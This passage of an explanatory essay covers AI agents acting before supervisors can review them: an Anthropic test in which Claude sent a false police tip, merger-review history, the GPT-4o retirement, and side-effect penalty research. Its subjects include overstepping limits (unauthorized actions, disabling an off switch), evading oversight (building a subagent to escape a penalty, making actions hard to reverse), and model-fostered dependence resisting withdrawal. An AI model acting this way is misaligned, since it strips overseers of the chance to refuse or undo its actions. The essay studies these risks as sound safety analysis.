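Anthropic had a record of the tip from the start, but the record did not prevent Claude from sending it. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that this is a general weakness of AI agents. People use agents so that they don't have to watch every step. Checking then falls to the software around the model, which sets its permissions, logs its actions and decides when it must pause. If that software mainly keeps logs, users have to check the actions themselves, often too late to change anything. They call this the "reduced-supervision paradox".

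The study covered 63 public documents about agents: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. Despite the title, the researchers didn't observe any agents, and their results don't show that agents behave worse when nobody is watching. One person judged how clearly each document described various functions. A checkpoint counted as clearly described only if it came before a consequential action. A vague promise of human oversight counted as partial at most.

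| Function | Clearly described | Partly described |
|---|---|---|
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 |
| Monitoring or records of actions | 37 | 23 |
| Checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 |
| Independent check on the result | 4 | 36 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 |
| Way to challenge an action | 1 | 28 |

Only one work clearly described a way to challenge an action, and it was about AI design in general, not agents. The overall pattern was the same in research papers and other sources. A simple word search also showed this pattern, with terms about tools and records appearing far more often than terms about checkpoints, recovery and appeals.

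This evidence is modest. Many of the documents are research papers about what agents can do, so there was little reason for them to describe an appeals process. Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents for their detail, not at random, and no second person checked the judgements. They acknowledge that companies may have controls they don't describe in public. They also have no data from users or people affected by an agent's actions, so the study can't show whether anyone notices a bad action in time or gets it corrected.

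One of their proposals is to give each consequential action an identifier that affected people can use to find the organisation responsible. This would have helped in Philadelphia, where the police had never agreed to take part in Anthropic's test and had no way to tell that the tip came from an AI. If the tip had carried a label and a contact address, anyone who opened it could have asked Anthropic about it in July.

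### Was the impact minimal?

Anthropic judges that the cases it has identified so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins. This is reasonable on the known facts, since no investigator followed up the tip and no official processed the visa applications.

But Anthropic can't take much credit for that. The tip did no harm because it landed in the police's spam folder, for reasons nobody has explained, and the applications had no effect because they were incomplete. The Philadelphia police similarly said that their safeguards had limited the impact but had not made the incident less serious. A supervisor deciding whether to run an agent on random web pages needs to know what a false tip would do on average, including at police departments where somebody reads it.

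Anthropic is also judging its own products, using only the cases it has found. An expert cited by Reuters suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents that they haven't detected or disclosed. That is speculation, but Anthropic's first scan did miss a break-in. A long review gap makes it harder to find out whether there were others, because by then some consequences may be difficult to trace back to the agent. It would help if Anthropic published how many test runs had access to real websites and in how many of them a model submitted something it shouldn't have, so that outsiders could estimate how often avoiding harm would depend on a submission landing in a spam folder.

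## Completed mergers and GPT-4o: reversal that became costly

Everyone involved wanted the PocketOS database back, and the only question was whether Railway could recover it. Other actions are easy to undo at first, but people come to rely on the results. Eventually the supervisor no longer wants to undo an action she would have refused at the start.

### When going back costs more than it is worth

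Let B be the benefit of undoing an action, and S(t) the cost of undoing it after time t. S(t) grows as people get used to the new arrangement, build on it and throw away what it replaced. A sensible supervisor reverses the action only while B is greater than S(t).

In an invented example, an AI assistant at a dental practice moves all the appointments to a new booking system without asking. The manager would have refused, because the old system suits the practice better, and having it back is worth $10,000 to her. Switching back would cost $1,000 on the first day. Every week adds another $1,500, as patients book ahead and the old records go out of date. After t weeks the cost is:

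S(t) = 1,000 + 1,500t

This cost reaches $10,000 after six weeks. The manager switches back if she finds out before then and keeps the new system if she finds out later. The table also shows what happens if the cost grows twice as fast.

| First review | Cost at $1,500 a week | Cost at $3,000 a week |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 week | $2,500, switches back | $4,000, switches back |
| After 4 weeks | $7,000, switches back | $13,000, keeps it |
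| After 13 weeks | $20,500, keeps it | $40,000, keeps it |

Not counting any trouble the new system causes in the meantime, the manager loses the smaller of B and S(t). At the slower rate, she loses $2,500 if she looks after one week and $10,000 if she looks after 13 weeks.

She isn't making a mistake when she keeps the new system after 13 weeks. She would have chosen the old one beforehand, and her opinion of the two systems hasn't changed, but going back would now cost $20,500.

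The assistant affects how fast its action becomes harder to reverse. If it trains the receptionists in the first week and writes to every patient, the difficulty might grow twice as fast, and a monthly review would then come too late. The assistant might do this simply out of diligence, but an agent that wanted its action to last would have a reason to do the same, because it raises q, the chance in the earlier gain formula that an unwanted action stays in place.

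Real costs can jump, for example when the old supplier closes the account, or fall if somebody makes it easier to switch.

### Midnight mergers

American merger law had this problem for decades. The Clayton Act of 1914 prohibited mergers that might substantially reduce competition, but it didn't require companies to tell the government before they merged. Baer (1996), in a speech as head of the competition bureau at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), describes the "midnight mergers" that resulted. Companies closed deals before the government heard about them, and it then had to sue to break up businesses that already existed.

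The most notorious case involved El Paso Natural Gas, the only company supplying gas to California. Pacific Northwest Pipeline wanted to sell gas there too, so El Paso bought it. The Department of Justice sued. After seven years, the Supreme Court ordered El Paso to sell the company "without delay". The sale took another ten years. The case went to the Supreme Court eight times, according to the FTC's history of merger review. By one estimate, El Paso made $10 million for every year it kept the company, which would come to about $170 million over the 17 years.

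The government eventually undid this merger, and a lawyer who worked on the case considered the divestiture a success. But the western gas market went without competition for a decade after the court declared the merger illegal.

Baer cites the economist Kenneth Elzinga, who judged 90% of the merger remedies he studied unsuccessful or deficient, at a time when the government was winning about 90% of its merger cases. Only four remedies were good enough. Three of them involved mergers that the government had stopped before completion, and the fourth involved a purchase of shares, which can leave the acquired company intact.

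According to a House of Representatives report, completed mergers were hard to undo because the buyer kept changing the acquired company while the case went through the courts. The buyer sold or replaced its equipment, merged its technology and trademarks with their own, and retrained or dismissed its staff. By the time the government won, there was often no separate company left to restore. In terms of the model, the government still wanted the old market back, but S(t) had grown throughout the five or six years an average case took.

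The AI incidents at PocketOS and in Philadelphia look like errors, but Congress concluded that companies had strong incentives to rush doubtful mergers through quietly and then drag out the lawsuit, because they kept the profits in the meantime and could expect a court to order no more than a token sale. It is hard to say how many did this on purpose. Between 1956 and 1971 the government challenged 167 mergers but sought a preliminary injunction, a court order to preserve the status quo during a case, in only 50. Baer infers that the government learned of nearly 70% of the problem mergers too late to ask for one, though it may sometimes have had other reasons not to ask.

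The FTC first tried to solve the problem in 1969, when it began requiring large companies to report big acquisitions in advance. But it could not make them wait for its review, so they had no reason to answer its questions quickly and could close the deal while FTC staff were still collecting information.

### The waiting period

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which President Ford signed on September 30, 1976, added the missing waiting period. According to the FTC's guide to the process, both sides of a large deal must notify the FTC and the Department of Justice, then wait 30 days before closing, or 15 if the deal is a cash tender offer or involves a bankruptcy. One of the two agencies takes the case and can end the wait early, let it run out, or issue a "second request" for documents and data.

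After a second request, the companies may not close the deal until they have substantially complied and then waited, usually another 30 days. The agency uses this time to decide whether to allow the deal, negotiate changes or ask a federal court to block it. If the agency does nothing, the companies may merge.

Under the old system, the merged company profited from every month of delay. Now the second waiting period doesn't start until the companies hand over what the agency asked for, so they have a reason to respond quickly. Baer compares El Paso with a gas merger that the FTC investigated in 1995. Questar, the only company carrying gas to Salt Lake City, wanted to buy half of its one potential competitor. The FTC prepared to go to court, and the companies dropped the deal within months.

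Few deals get that far. The FTC's latest annual figures show that companies reported 2,006 transactions in fiscal year 2025. The two agencies took 18 enforcement actions, at least one of them over an unreported deal. The law firm Epstein Becker Green counts 41 second requests, about 2.1% of reported deals. These figures don't count the harmful mergers that companies never proposed because they expected a review.

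The other 98% of deals also have to go through the process. Filing fees run from $35,000 to $2.46 million, according to the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026). The FTC estimated that preparing a filing took an average of 37 hours, or 68 with the longer form it adopted in 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026) explains that a federal court struck down the new form in February 2026. The court noted that 92% of reported deals prompt no investigation, and that the FTC couldn't name one illegal merger in 46 years that the longer form would have prevented. The FTC has appealed.

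The court objected to the extra paperwork, not to the waiting period. The waiting period is much easier to defend because it gives the agencies time to act while S(t) is still close to zero.

### Deals that escape review

Most deals are too small for the rule to apply. The Congressional Research Service, citing the FTC, puts reportable deals at 15–20% of the American total. In 2026 companies don't have to report a deal worth $133.9 million or less. Between $133.9 million and $535.5 million, whether they have to report it depends on the size of the companies, and above $535.5 million they generally have to report it regardless of size. The agencies can still challenge a small merger after it closes, or a large one that they let through, but they rarely do.

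Some transactions fall outside merger review because of their form. In a "reverse acquihire", a company hires another firm's key employees and licenses its technology without formally buying the firm. In March 2026 the agencies asked the public whether the rules should change to cover such deals.

A company may also arrange a deal to fall just below the threshold. The FTC accused Edwards Lifesciences of doing this when it bought JC Medical, a maker of heart valve devices, in July 2024 for $115 million plus later payments. The threshold was then $119.5 million. According to the complaint, Edwards also agreed to invest $25 million in the seller, which together with the purchase price should have triggered a review. A day after the purchase, Edwards tried to buy JC Medical's only competitor. If the allegations are true, this is another example of the nearest unblocked strategy, used here by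 a company rather than an AI.

Edwards and the seller agreed in July 2026 to pay $12 million, a record for failing to file, while denying wrongdoing. They could have faced more than $38 million, according to Davis Polk's *FTC secures record-breaking fines for failure to file HSR*, since the maximum penalty is $53,088 per day of violation. The FTC's announcement doesn't mention any order to sell JC Medical. But a court had already blocked the second purchase, so the two competing devices remained under separate ownership.

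Other companies file and then start merging before the wait is over, which lawyers call "gun-jumping". Gibson Dunn's *FTC Secures Record Gun Jumping Penalty* (2025) reports that three oil producers agreed in January 2025 to pay $5.6 million, the largest American penalty for gun-jumping. The FTC alleged that XCL and Verdun took control of much of EP Energy's business as soon as the three signed the deal in July 2021, and kept it for 94 days when they should have been waiting. They stopped EP's planned drilling and coordinated with it on customers' contracts and prices, and EP ran short of oil while prices were at multi-year highs.

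No shares had changed hands yet, but wells that EP hadn't drilled couldn't supply oil that autumn. A rule that only delayed the formal closing would not have covered this. The penalty was just 0.4% of the deal's $1.4 billion price, so a buyer in a hurry might regard it as an ordinary expense. The agencies' power to refuse the deal is probably a stronger deterrent. Here they made the companies sell EP's entire Utah business before they would let the merger go ahead.

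### The removal and return of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI tried to withdraw GPT-4o, a model that people had come to depend on. It had launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as the default in ChatGPT for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On August 7, it released GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT as each account received GPT-5.

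Willison (2025) noted the next day, in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, that there was no transition period. Software developers could still use the old models through OpenAI's API, but ChatGPT's ordinary users, then about 700 million a week, could not. OpenAI wanted to remove a confusing menu of models, which had left many people on GPT-4o simply because it was the default. It also presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance, which was a safety argument for the change, whether or not it influenced the timing.

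OpenAI was the supervisor here, and it soon had trouble undoing its own decision to make GPT-4o the everyday assistant of a very large number of people. On August 8 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring the model back for Plus subscribers. By August 12 all paying users could choose it again, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. In a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, he called it a mistake to withdraw models so suddenly when people depended on them for their work.

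Users' objections were not only about work. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the first nine days. About 13% described practical dependence, such as a creative business built around the model, and about 27% described a personal attachment to it. Many users also resented having no say. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are hardly typical users, so the percentages can't be generalised to all ChatGPT users.

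Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, found expressions of attachment in 78% of 74 Japanese posts and 38% of 76 English posts, all from August 8 and 9. Naito argues that attachment shortens the period in which a company or regulator can still change a model without resistance. This is the same idea as a rising S(t), but two days of posts can't show how attachment grows over time. Wu cites better evidence for that, a 12-week study of 25 users of the companion chatbot Replika, which found that their relationships with it generally formed gradually.

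### The retirement in February 2026

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, and this time did not bring it back. OpenAI (2026) had announced the date on January 29, giving users 15 days' notice. Some business and education customers kept GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

Some users still resisted the shutdown. Small (2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model, and that one woman wept over the "death" of her AI husband, Barry. Fortune (2026) describes a small group of users begging Altman not to shut it down.

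But withdrawing the model had become easier. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It had also made newer models warmer and let users adjust their tone, so people who missed the old style had alternatives. OpenAI probably also had more reason to withdraw the model, since it was facing several wrongful death lawsuits that named GPT-4o, though its announcement didn't mention them.

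OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users, so the share of those users who chose it may have been much higher than 0.1%. Even 0.1% of the previous August's 700 million weekly users would be 700,000 people. Still, the retirement shows that dependence can make a reversal harder without making it impossible, and that the supervisor can make it easier again. The manager of the dental practice could do something similar by running both booking systems for a month before switching back.

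Nobody has shown that GPT-4o sought this dependence. People liked the way it talked, and OpenAI made it the default for 15 months, which may be enough to explain their attachment. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. That would be a safety problem even if the model had no wish to survive.

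*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an online essay, describes chatbot "personas" that persuaded users to promote certain interests, including the creation of more such personas. This is one observer's account of a pattern, and it doesn't establish what any model was trying to do. A reply, *Persona Parasitology*, distinguishes a persona's intentions from how well the pattern spreads. A persona that people grow attached to may last longer than one they don't, even if it doesn't intend to.

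### When the supervisor chooses to keep the result

At the 13-week review, the dental practice's assistant could tell the manager what it had done, show her the figures and sincerely offer to switch everything back. She would tell it not to bother. Since that would be her only instruction, the assistant would never have disobeyed her.

Here the supervisor could still order the action reversed, but she freely decides not to. With a deleted file, her objection would come too late to help. Because she gives no order, a deference drive that responds to orders is never triggered. Anyone who checks the records later will find her genuine, dated approval.

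Her decision to keep the system is poor evidence that the assistant was right to install it. A better test is to ask which system she would choose if switching were free. She would still pick the old one, and a drive that penalised the assistant according to this answer would at least count the $10,000. But her tastes may change along with her costs. Many GPT-4o users presumably had no strong opinion about the model in its first week, and a year later some considered it a friend. Asking early helps, as does asking someone who hasn't been using the new arrangement.

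Merger law also has a remedy for deals that have already closed. A "hold-separate" order requires the buyer to run the acquired business apart from its own until the case is over. An AI could work under a similar rule, which would be less restrictive than making it ask before every change. The dental assistant could try the new booking system with a few patients, but would have to keep the old one running and up to date until the manager had reviewed the change. Switching back would then cost about $1,000 whether she reviewed it after one week or 13, though the practice would have to pay for two systems in the meantime. The rule would work less well for a chatbot, because people get attached to a model by using it, even if the previous one is still available.

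## Gridworld experiments: penalties for irreversible effects

A hold-separate order protects something a court has named, such as an acquired business, but an AI will come across many things that no one has thought to list. Between 2018 and 2021, several research groups therefore tried to make agents avoid irreversible effects in general, by deducting reward whenever an action closed off options. They tested this mostly in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds of squares in which an agent learns by trial and error.

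Such a penalty has to let some irreversible effects through. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, contrast an agent that breaks a vase by taking a shortcut with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. The agent could have walked round the vase, but nobody can make an omelette from whole eggs. A ban on irreversible actions would rule out both. A deduction can outweigh the few seconds saved by the shortcut and still leave the omelette worth making. The agent's total reward at each step becomes:

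r − β · d(s; s′)

Here r is the task reward, s is the state of the world after the action, and s′ is the baseline state that the designers compare s to. The term d measures the damage relative to the baseline, and β is the weight of the penalty.

### Counting the states an agent can still reach

The simplest d is 1 if the agent can no longer get back to the baseline and 0 if it can. But an agent that has broken one vase then has nothing more to lose by breaking another ninety-nine. Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, counts how much the agent has put out of reach:

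d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every possible state x, and |S| is the number of states. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. If x is N steps from s, R(s; x) is γᴺ, where γ is a discount of at most 1. With γ = 1, R is 1 for a state the agent can reach and 0 for one it can't. Because of the max, the penalty counts only losses of reachability.

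In an invented grid of four squares, the agent starts at the top left and has to reach the bottom right. A vase at the top right breaks if the agent steps there, while the bottom left is empty. This world has seven states: three with the vase intact and the agent on one of the other squares, and four with the vase broken and the agent on any square. At the start, the agent can reach all seven. If it steps down, it still can, so the penalty is 0. If it steps right, it can no longer reach the three states with an intact vase, so the penalty is 3/7, or about 0.43. Both routes take two steps, so any β above 0 makes the agent avoid the vase, even without an instruction to protect it.

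The measure also grows with the damage. Two vases have four possible states, since each can be whole or broken. Breaking one vase makes two of those states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both makes three unreachable, for a penalty of 0.75.

### Keeping other goals attainable

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary goals that the agent never has to pursue. It loses reward for any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

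R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the task reward for action a in state s. Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as it could. ∅ means doing nothing, λ is the penalty's weight, and the division keeps the penalty on a sensible scale.

In the four-square grid, suppose the auxiliary goals are to stand at the bottom right with the vase whole and to stand at the top left. A goal that is N steps away is worth 0.9ᴺ. If the agent does nothing, the goals are worth 0.81 and 1. Stepping down makes them worth 0.9 each, a total change of 0.19. Stepping onto the vase makes them worth 0 and 0.9, a total change of 0.91. Dividing each change by 1.81, the sum of the do-nothing values, and multiplying by λ gives penalties of about 0.10λ for stepping down and 0.50λ for stepping onto the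 vase.

Nearly half of the penalty for stepping down comes from getting closer to a goal, because AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. The penalty on gains also matters for the off switch.

Turner and colleagues generated their auxiliary goals at random, usually 30 at a time, and found that five were enough. They attribute this to abilities being linked. For example, wrecking a machine in a factory interferes with almost anything one might want to do there, including what the designers wanted but failed to specify.

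### Three baselines and their failures

The obvious baseline for such a penalty is the state of the world when the agent starts. Krakovna and colleagues tried this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish travels along a conveyor belt to a hungry customer. Because eating the dish is irreversible, the penalized agent took it off the belt on its way to its own goal. It scored 0 on a scale where 1 is ideal, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. A supervisor would not want an assistant to obstruct her irreversible decisions in this way.

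Another baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. With this baseline, the agent doesn't interfere with the customer, but it may undo its own good work. In a second test, the agent earned 50 points for saving a vase from falling off the end of a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so a rescued vase counted as a deviation from the baseline at every later step. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its 50 points and then put the vase back on the belt, where it would break.

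The stepwise inaction baseline compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once for each change and gains nothing by reversing it afterwards. Every penalty that used this baseline did well in both tests.

A penalty that compares each action with doing nothing at that step has trouble with delayed effects. When the agent puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still whole, so there is little to penalise. By the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline, because it would happen even if the agent did nothing. The penalty would miss most pre-committed actions, such as a scheduled email, for the same reason. The remedy is to simulate the world with and without the action further into the future, assuming the agent does nothing more in either case, and compare the results.

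Doing nothing can also be harmful. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving along a winding road. Doing nothing for one step would crash the car, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in it. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, add that such a driver might decide that letting go of the wheel was the least disruptive option.

### Disabling the off switch before anyone uses it

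Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid. The side effects were wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. The agent earned 1 point for completing the task, and the researchers deducted 2 points for the side effect from a score hidden from the agent.

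The off-switch world is a small example of a fait accompli. The agent is shut down after two steps, before it can reach its goal, unless it disables the off-switch first. The best outcome is for the agent to leave the switch alone and not reach its goal.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |
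| AUP, starting-state baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| AUP, inaction baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| AUP, losses only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP, no look-ahead | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Full AUP | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |

Agents penalized only for losing abilities disabled the switch because staying on doesn't reduce any of their abilities. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern in this gridworld with the inaction baseline. The two groups' results differ for the starting-state baseline, which kept agents from disabling the switch in Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, so the result seems to depend on implementation details.

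The version without look-ahead failed because the agent could avoid nearly all of the penalty by disabling the switch a step early. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, and γ is 0.996, the value Turner and colleagues used. Disabling the switch at the first step makes this goal worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Doing nothing at the first step leaves it worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the second. The penalty before scaling is therefore only 1. Comparing with being shut down instead would have made it 250.

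Full AUP simulates nine steps for both options, disabling the off switch and leaving it alone. At the end, the agent is still running if it disabled the switch and is off if it didn't. Because of this difference, disabling the switch carries a heavy penalty, so the agent leaves it alone.

Raising λ doesn't fix the version without look-ahead. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which removes every auxiliary ability and incurs a penalty of exactly λ, so success is worth 1 − λ. At the standard λ of 0.67, that is 0.33, which is enough to make disabling the switch worthwhile. When λ is above 1, the agent leaves the switch alone because reaching the goal has negative value, which also makes the agent useless in the other worlds.

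### SafeLife

These gridworlds have a few dozen states each, while SafeLife, which Wainwright and Eckersley built, has billions. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or removing red cells. The fragile green patterns nearby don't affect its score, but careless moves can destroy them, and the damage may spread.

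Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained AUP agents there for five or six million steps. The single auxiliary goal was to maximise a number computed from pictures of the board by a neural network that had learned to compress them. Nobody chose what the number stood for. The table compares AUP with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

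| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while other cells grow at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about the same |

A cruder penalty on every changed cell protected the green patterns better in two of the still worlds, but it reduced the agent's reward. Where cells grew at random, an agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned no reward. AUP only lightly penalized an agent for pushing a crate aside and putting it back later.

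These are good results for an auxiliary goal that wasn't designed to represent anything. But between a quarter and three quarters of the damage still occurred with AUP, and AUP affects only the behavior the agent eventually learns. Turner and colleagues warn that the agent can still make serious mistakes during training.

### Learning what can't be undone

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) used the order of events to train a neural network to recognize irreversible actions. In *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Ferret (2021) gives the example of a glass that falls off a table and is always on the table before it is in pieces, whereas a rubber ball bounces back, so it is on the table about as often after being on the floor as before. The network was given shuffled pairs of moments from the agent's experience and learned to predict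 which came first. If it assigns a very high probability to one order, the agent treats the step from the earlier moment to the later one as irreversible.

Grinsztajn and colleagues define an action's reversibility as the agent's best chance of getting back to the state it was in before. They prove that if an agent's usual behaviour undoes an action with probability φ, the states before and after the action must appear in reverse order at least φ/2 of the time. So if the reverse order almost never appears, the agent hardly ever undoes the action, but that could just be habit. If an agent always sweeps the kitchen before the hall, the network may misclassify leaving the kitchen as irreversible. The method relies on the agent varying its behaviour enough to prevent this.

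The agent can use these estimates as a penalty or as a filter that rejects irreversible actions before they happen. With the penalty, an agent crossing a field kept to the path, while an ordinary agent took a shortcut across the grass and left a brown trail. With the filter, even an agent that moved at random balanced a pole on a cart for the full 50,000 steps, compared with fewer than 3,000 for standard agents.

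A filter of this kind works however long the review gap is, because it blocks an action before the agent takes it. But it also blocks irreversible actions that the task requires. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, only about 1% of actions are irreversible, yet Ferret estimates that half of the levels need at least one, so a perfect filter would make those levels impossible. The penalised agent, by contrast, solved nearly all of the levels.

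*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for looking only a short time ahead and for using one threshold everywhere. It proposes a running estimate of whether the agent will return to an earlier state, and a way to roll back bad moves. Rollback helps only where somebody can restore the earlier state. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a similar classifier to decide when a robot needs a person. The classifier checks the robot's current state, so the robot may ask for help after the step that caused the trouble.

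### Choosing the weight

These penalties are the same whether or not the supervisor agreed to the action, so they are of limited use against an agent that acts before asking.

Let I be the size of an action's irreversible effect. The penalty lowers the value of the finished action from V to V − λI, whether or not the agent asked first. If the supervisor can't undo the action and shows no displeasure afterwards, the earlier formula for the gain from acting first becomes:

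r(V − λI) + c

As before, r is the chance she would refuse, and c is the loss from waiting. The table uses V = 10, r = 0.6, I = 4 and c = 0.

| λ | Value of the action | Gain from acting first | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | acts without asking |
| 1 | 6 | 3.6 | acts without asking |
| 2 | 2 | 1.2 | acts without asking |
| 3 | −2 | none | never acts, even with permission |

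At λ = 2.5, the agent switches from acting without asking to being useless. No penalty weight makes it ask, because the gain stays positive as long as the action is worth doing.

The penalty does influence how the agent acts. Suppose the agent could do the same job by a method with no irreversible effect, and the supervisor would undo the result nine times out of ten if she objected. Acting first with this method is worth 4 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 10 = 4.6 on average, and the irreversible method is worth 10 − 4λ, so the agent chooses the reversible method once λ is above 1.35. It still doesn't ask, but she can correct it afterwards. In this example the designers want λ to be above 1.35 but below 2.5, so that the agent stays useful on jobs with no reversible method. Other jobs would need a different range.

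Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the penalty's weight automatically. They gave a language model a penalty modelled on AUP. Five weaker models score each option on matters such as harm and honesty, and the penalty is the total difference between these scores and those for a cautious default. After each step, the weight changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the harm just done, from 0 to 1, α is the rate of harm the designers will accept, and η controls the size of the adjustment. With η and α both at 0.1, a step with maximum harm raises the weight by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01.

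They tried this on a text adventure game that offers rewards for unethical choices, with ten runs of 100 steps for each setting.

| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest option | 0% | 35.0 |

The method kept violations near the target, and the loosest target did not reduce reward. But the weight rises only after a violation, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to very rare catastrophes. Their bound also allows for slow feedback. If harm takes up to D steps to be detected, the total harm can rise by as much as D. That increase is tiny relative to a million steps, but it could still mean many deleted databases.

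### Building a second agent

AUP measures what the agent itself could do, and an agent could exploit this by building another machine. Suppose it assembles a robot without getting any closer to or further from its auxiliary goals. It programs the robot to wait a few steps and then finish the task by whatever means work best, switches it on, and does nothing from then on. Under the stepwise baseline, an agent that does nothing incurs no penalty, even if the robot destroys everything in the grid.

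Simulating more future steps helps only partly. An agent that knows the simulation covers nine steps can program a robot it has built to wait for ten. If the simulation has no limit, the agent can program the robot to leave the agent's own abilities unchanged and otherwise act without restriction.

The part of the penalty that limits losses is harder to evade, at least under the inaction baseline. An agent that gave its only set of wheels to the robot would lose abilities and incur a penalty. The part that limits gains, which protected the off switch, is easier to evade because the new abilities belong to the robot.

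Switching on the robot is a pre-committed action. If the supervisor orders the first agent to stop, it will obey, but it was already idle and the order doesn't stop the robot. Designers can't easily fix this by adding the robot's abilities to the agent's, because they would first have to define what counts as a second agent. A script on a timer would work as well as a robot, and so might a heavy barrel at the top of a slope. The experiments in the five gridworlds didn't test any of this, because their agents could only move about and push things.

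### Ranking deference above low impact

An agent with a reversibility penalty still needs a separate reason to ask its supervisor, which the deference term in Nayebi's design provides. The low-impact term ranks fourth of the design's five terms, just above the task. It extends AUP to an agent that is unsure of the world's state by penalising the average change that an action makes to the expected value of each auxiliary goal.

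The ranking depends on gaps between the weights. Let α₁ to α₅ be the weights from deference down to the task, B the most that the task can gain or lose, and m the smallest impact that counts. Nayebi requires:

- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₄ > (2B/m)α₅

With B = 10, m = 0.1 and a weight of 1 on the task, the weight on low impact must be above 200. Weights of 313, 203, 202, 201 and 1 would work. With low impact weighted at 201, the smallest impact that counts carries a penalty of 20.1, slightly more than the difference of 20 between the best and worst results on the task. If m were 0.001, the weight on low impact would have to be above 20,000.

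Taken literally, this ranking means that the penalty for impact applies even after the supervisor approves an action, and that it outweighs any reward from the task. Such an agent would avoid proposing the omelette unless the designers chose auxiliary goals that don't involve eggs.

Nayebi requires every subagent the AI creates to inherit the same five values. A timer or a barrel can't inherit values, but the AI would have to wait for approval before setting one off.

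The guarantee for many rounds is much weaker than the one for a single round, because it requires the safety margin of each term to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the four safety weights and Bα₅. The margin for low impact is at most α₄, and the four safety weights add up to more than 4α₄, so the requirement can be met only if γ is below 1/9, meaning the agent cares less than a ninth as much about the next round as about this one. For a ten-round game with such a γ, the bound on the chance of failure multiplies the agent's errors by more than 400 million. A bound this loose offers little reassurance about an agent that plans ahead, though it doesn't show that the design would fail.

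Nayebi suggests ways to estimate all five terms in current language models, and says the measure of impact works on chats of about 4,000 tokens, or a few thousand words. Extending it to agents that use tools for hours is future work.

### Side effects in language-model agents

Language-model agents would benefit from more restraint. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the model did something it had no authority to do, such as changing the wrong record or contacting the wrong person. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the rate was still 12.8%. It rose to 38.8% on ambiguous requests, where asking a short question would often have prevented the mistake.

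*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that do each other favours and so bypass the intended workflow. When the researchers deducted points for harm and kept reminding the agents about it, some agents chose safer changes, such as narrower permissions. Others made no change, including in one case where the original favour was safe. A larger λ in the formula produces much the same two responses. Keeping a reviewer available throughout had a clearer effect. Favours fell from 54% to 0%, and the agents that needed help passed 93% of their tasks, up from 54%.

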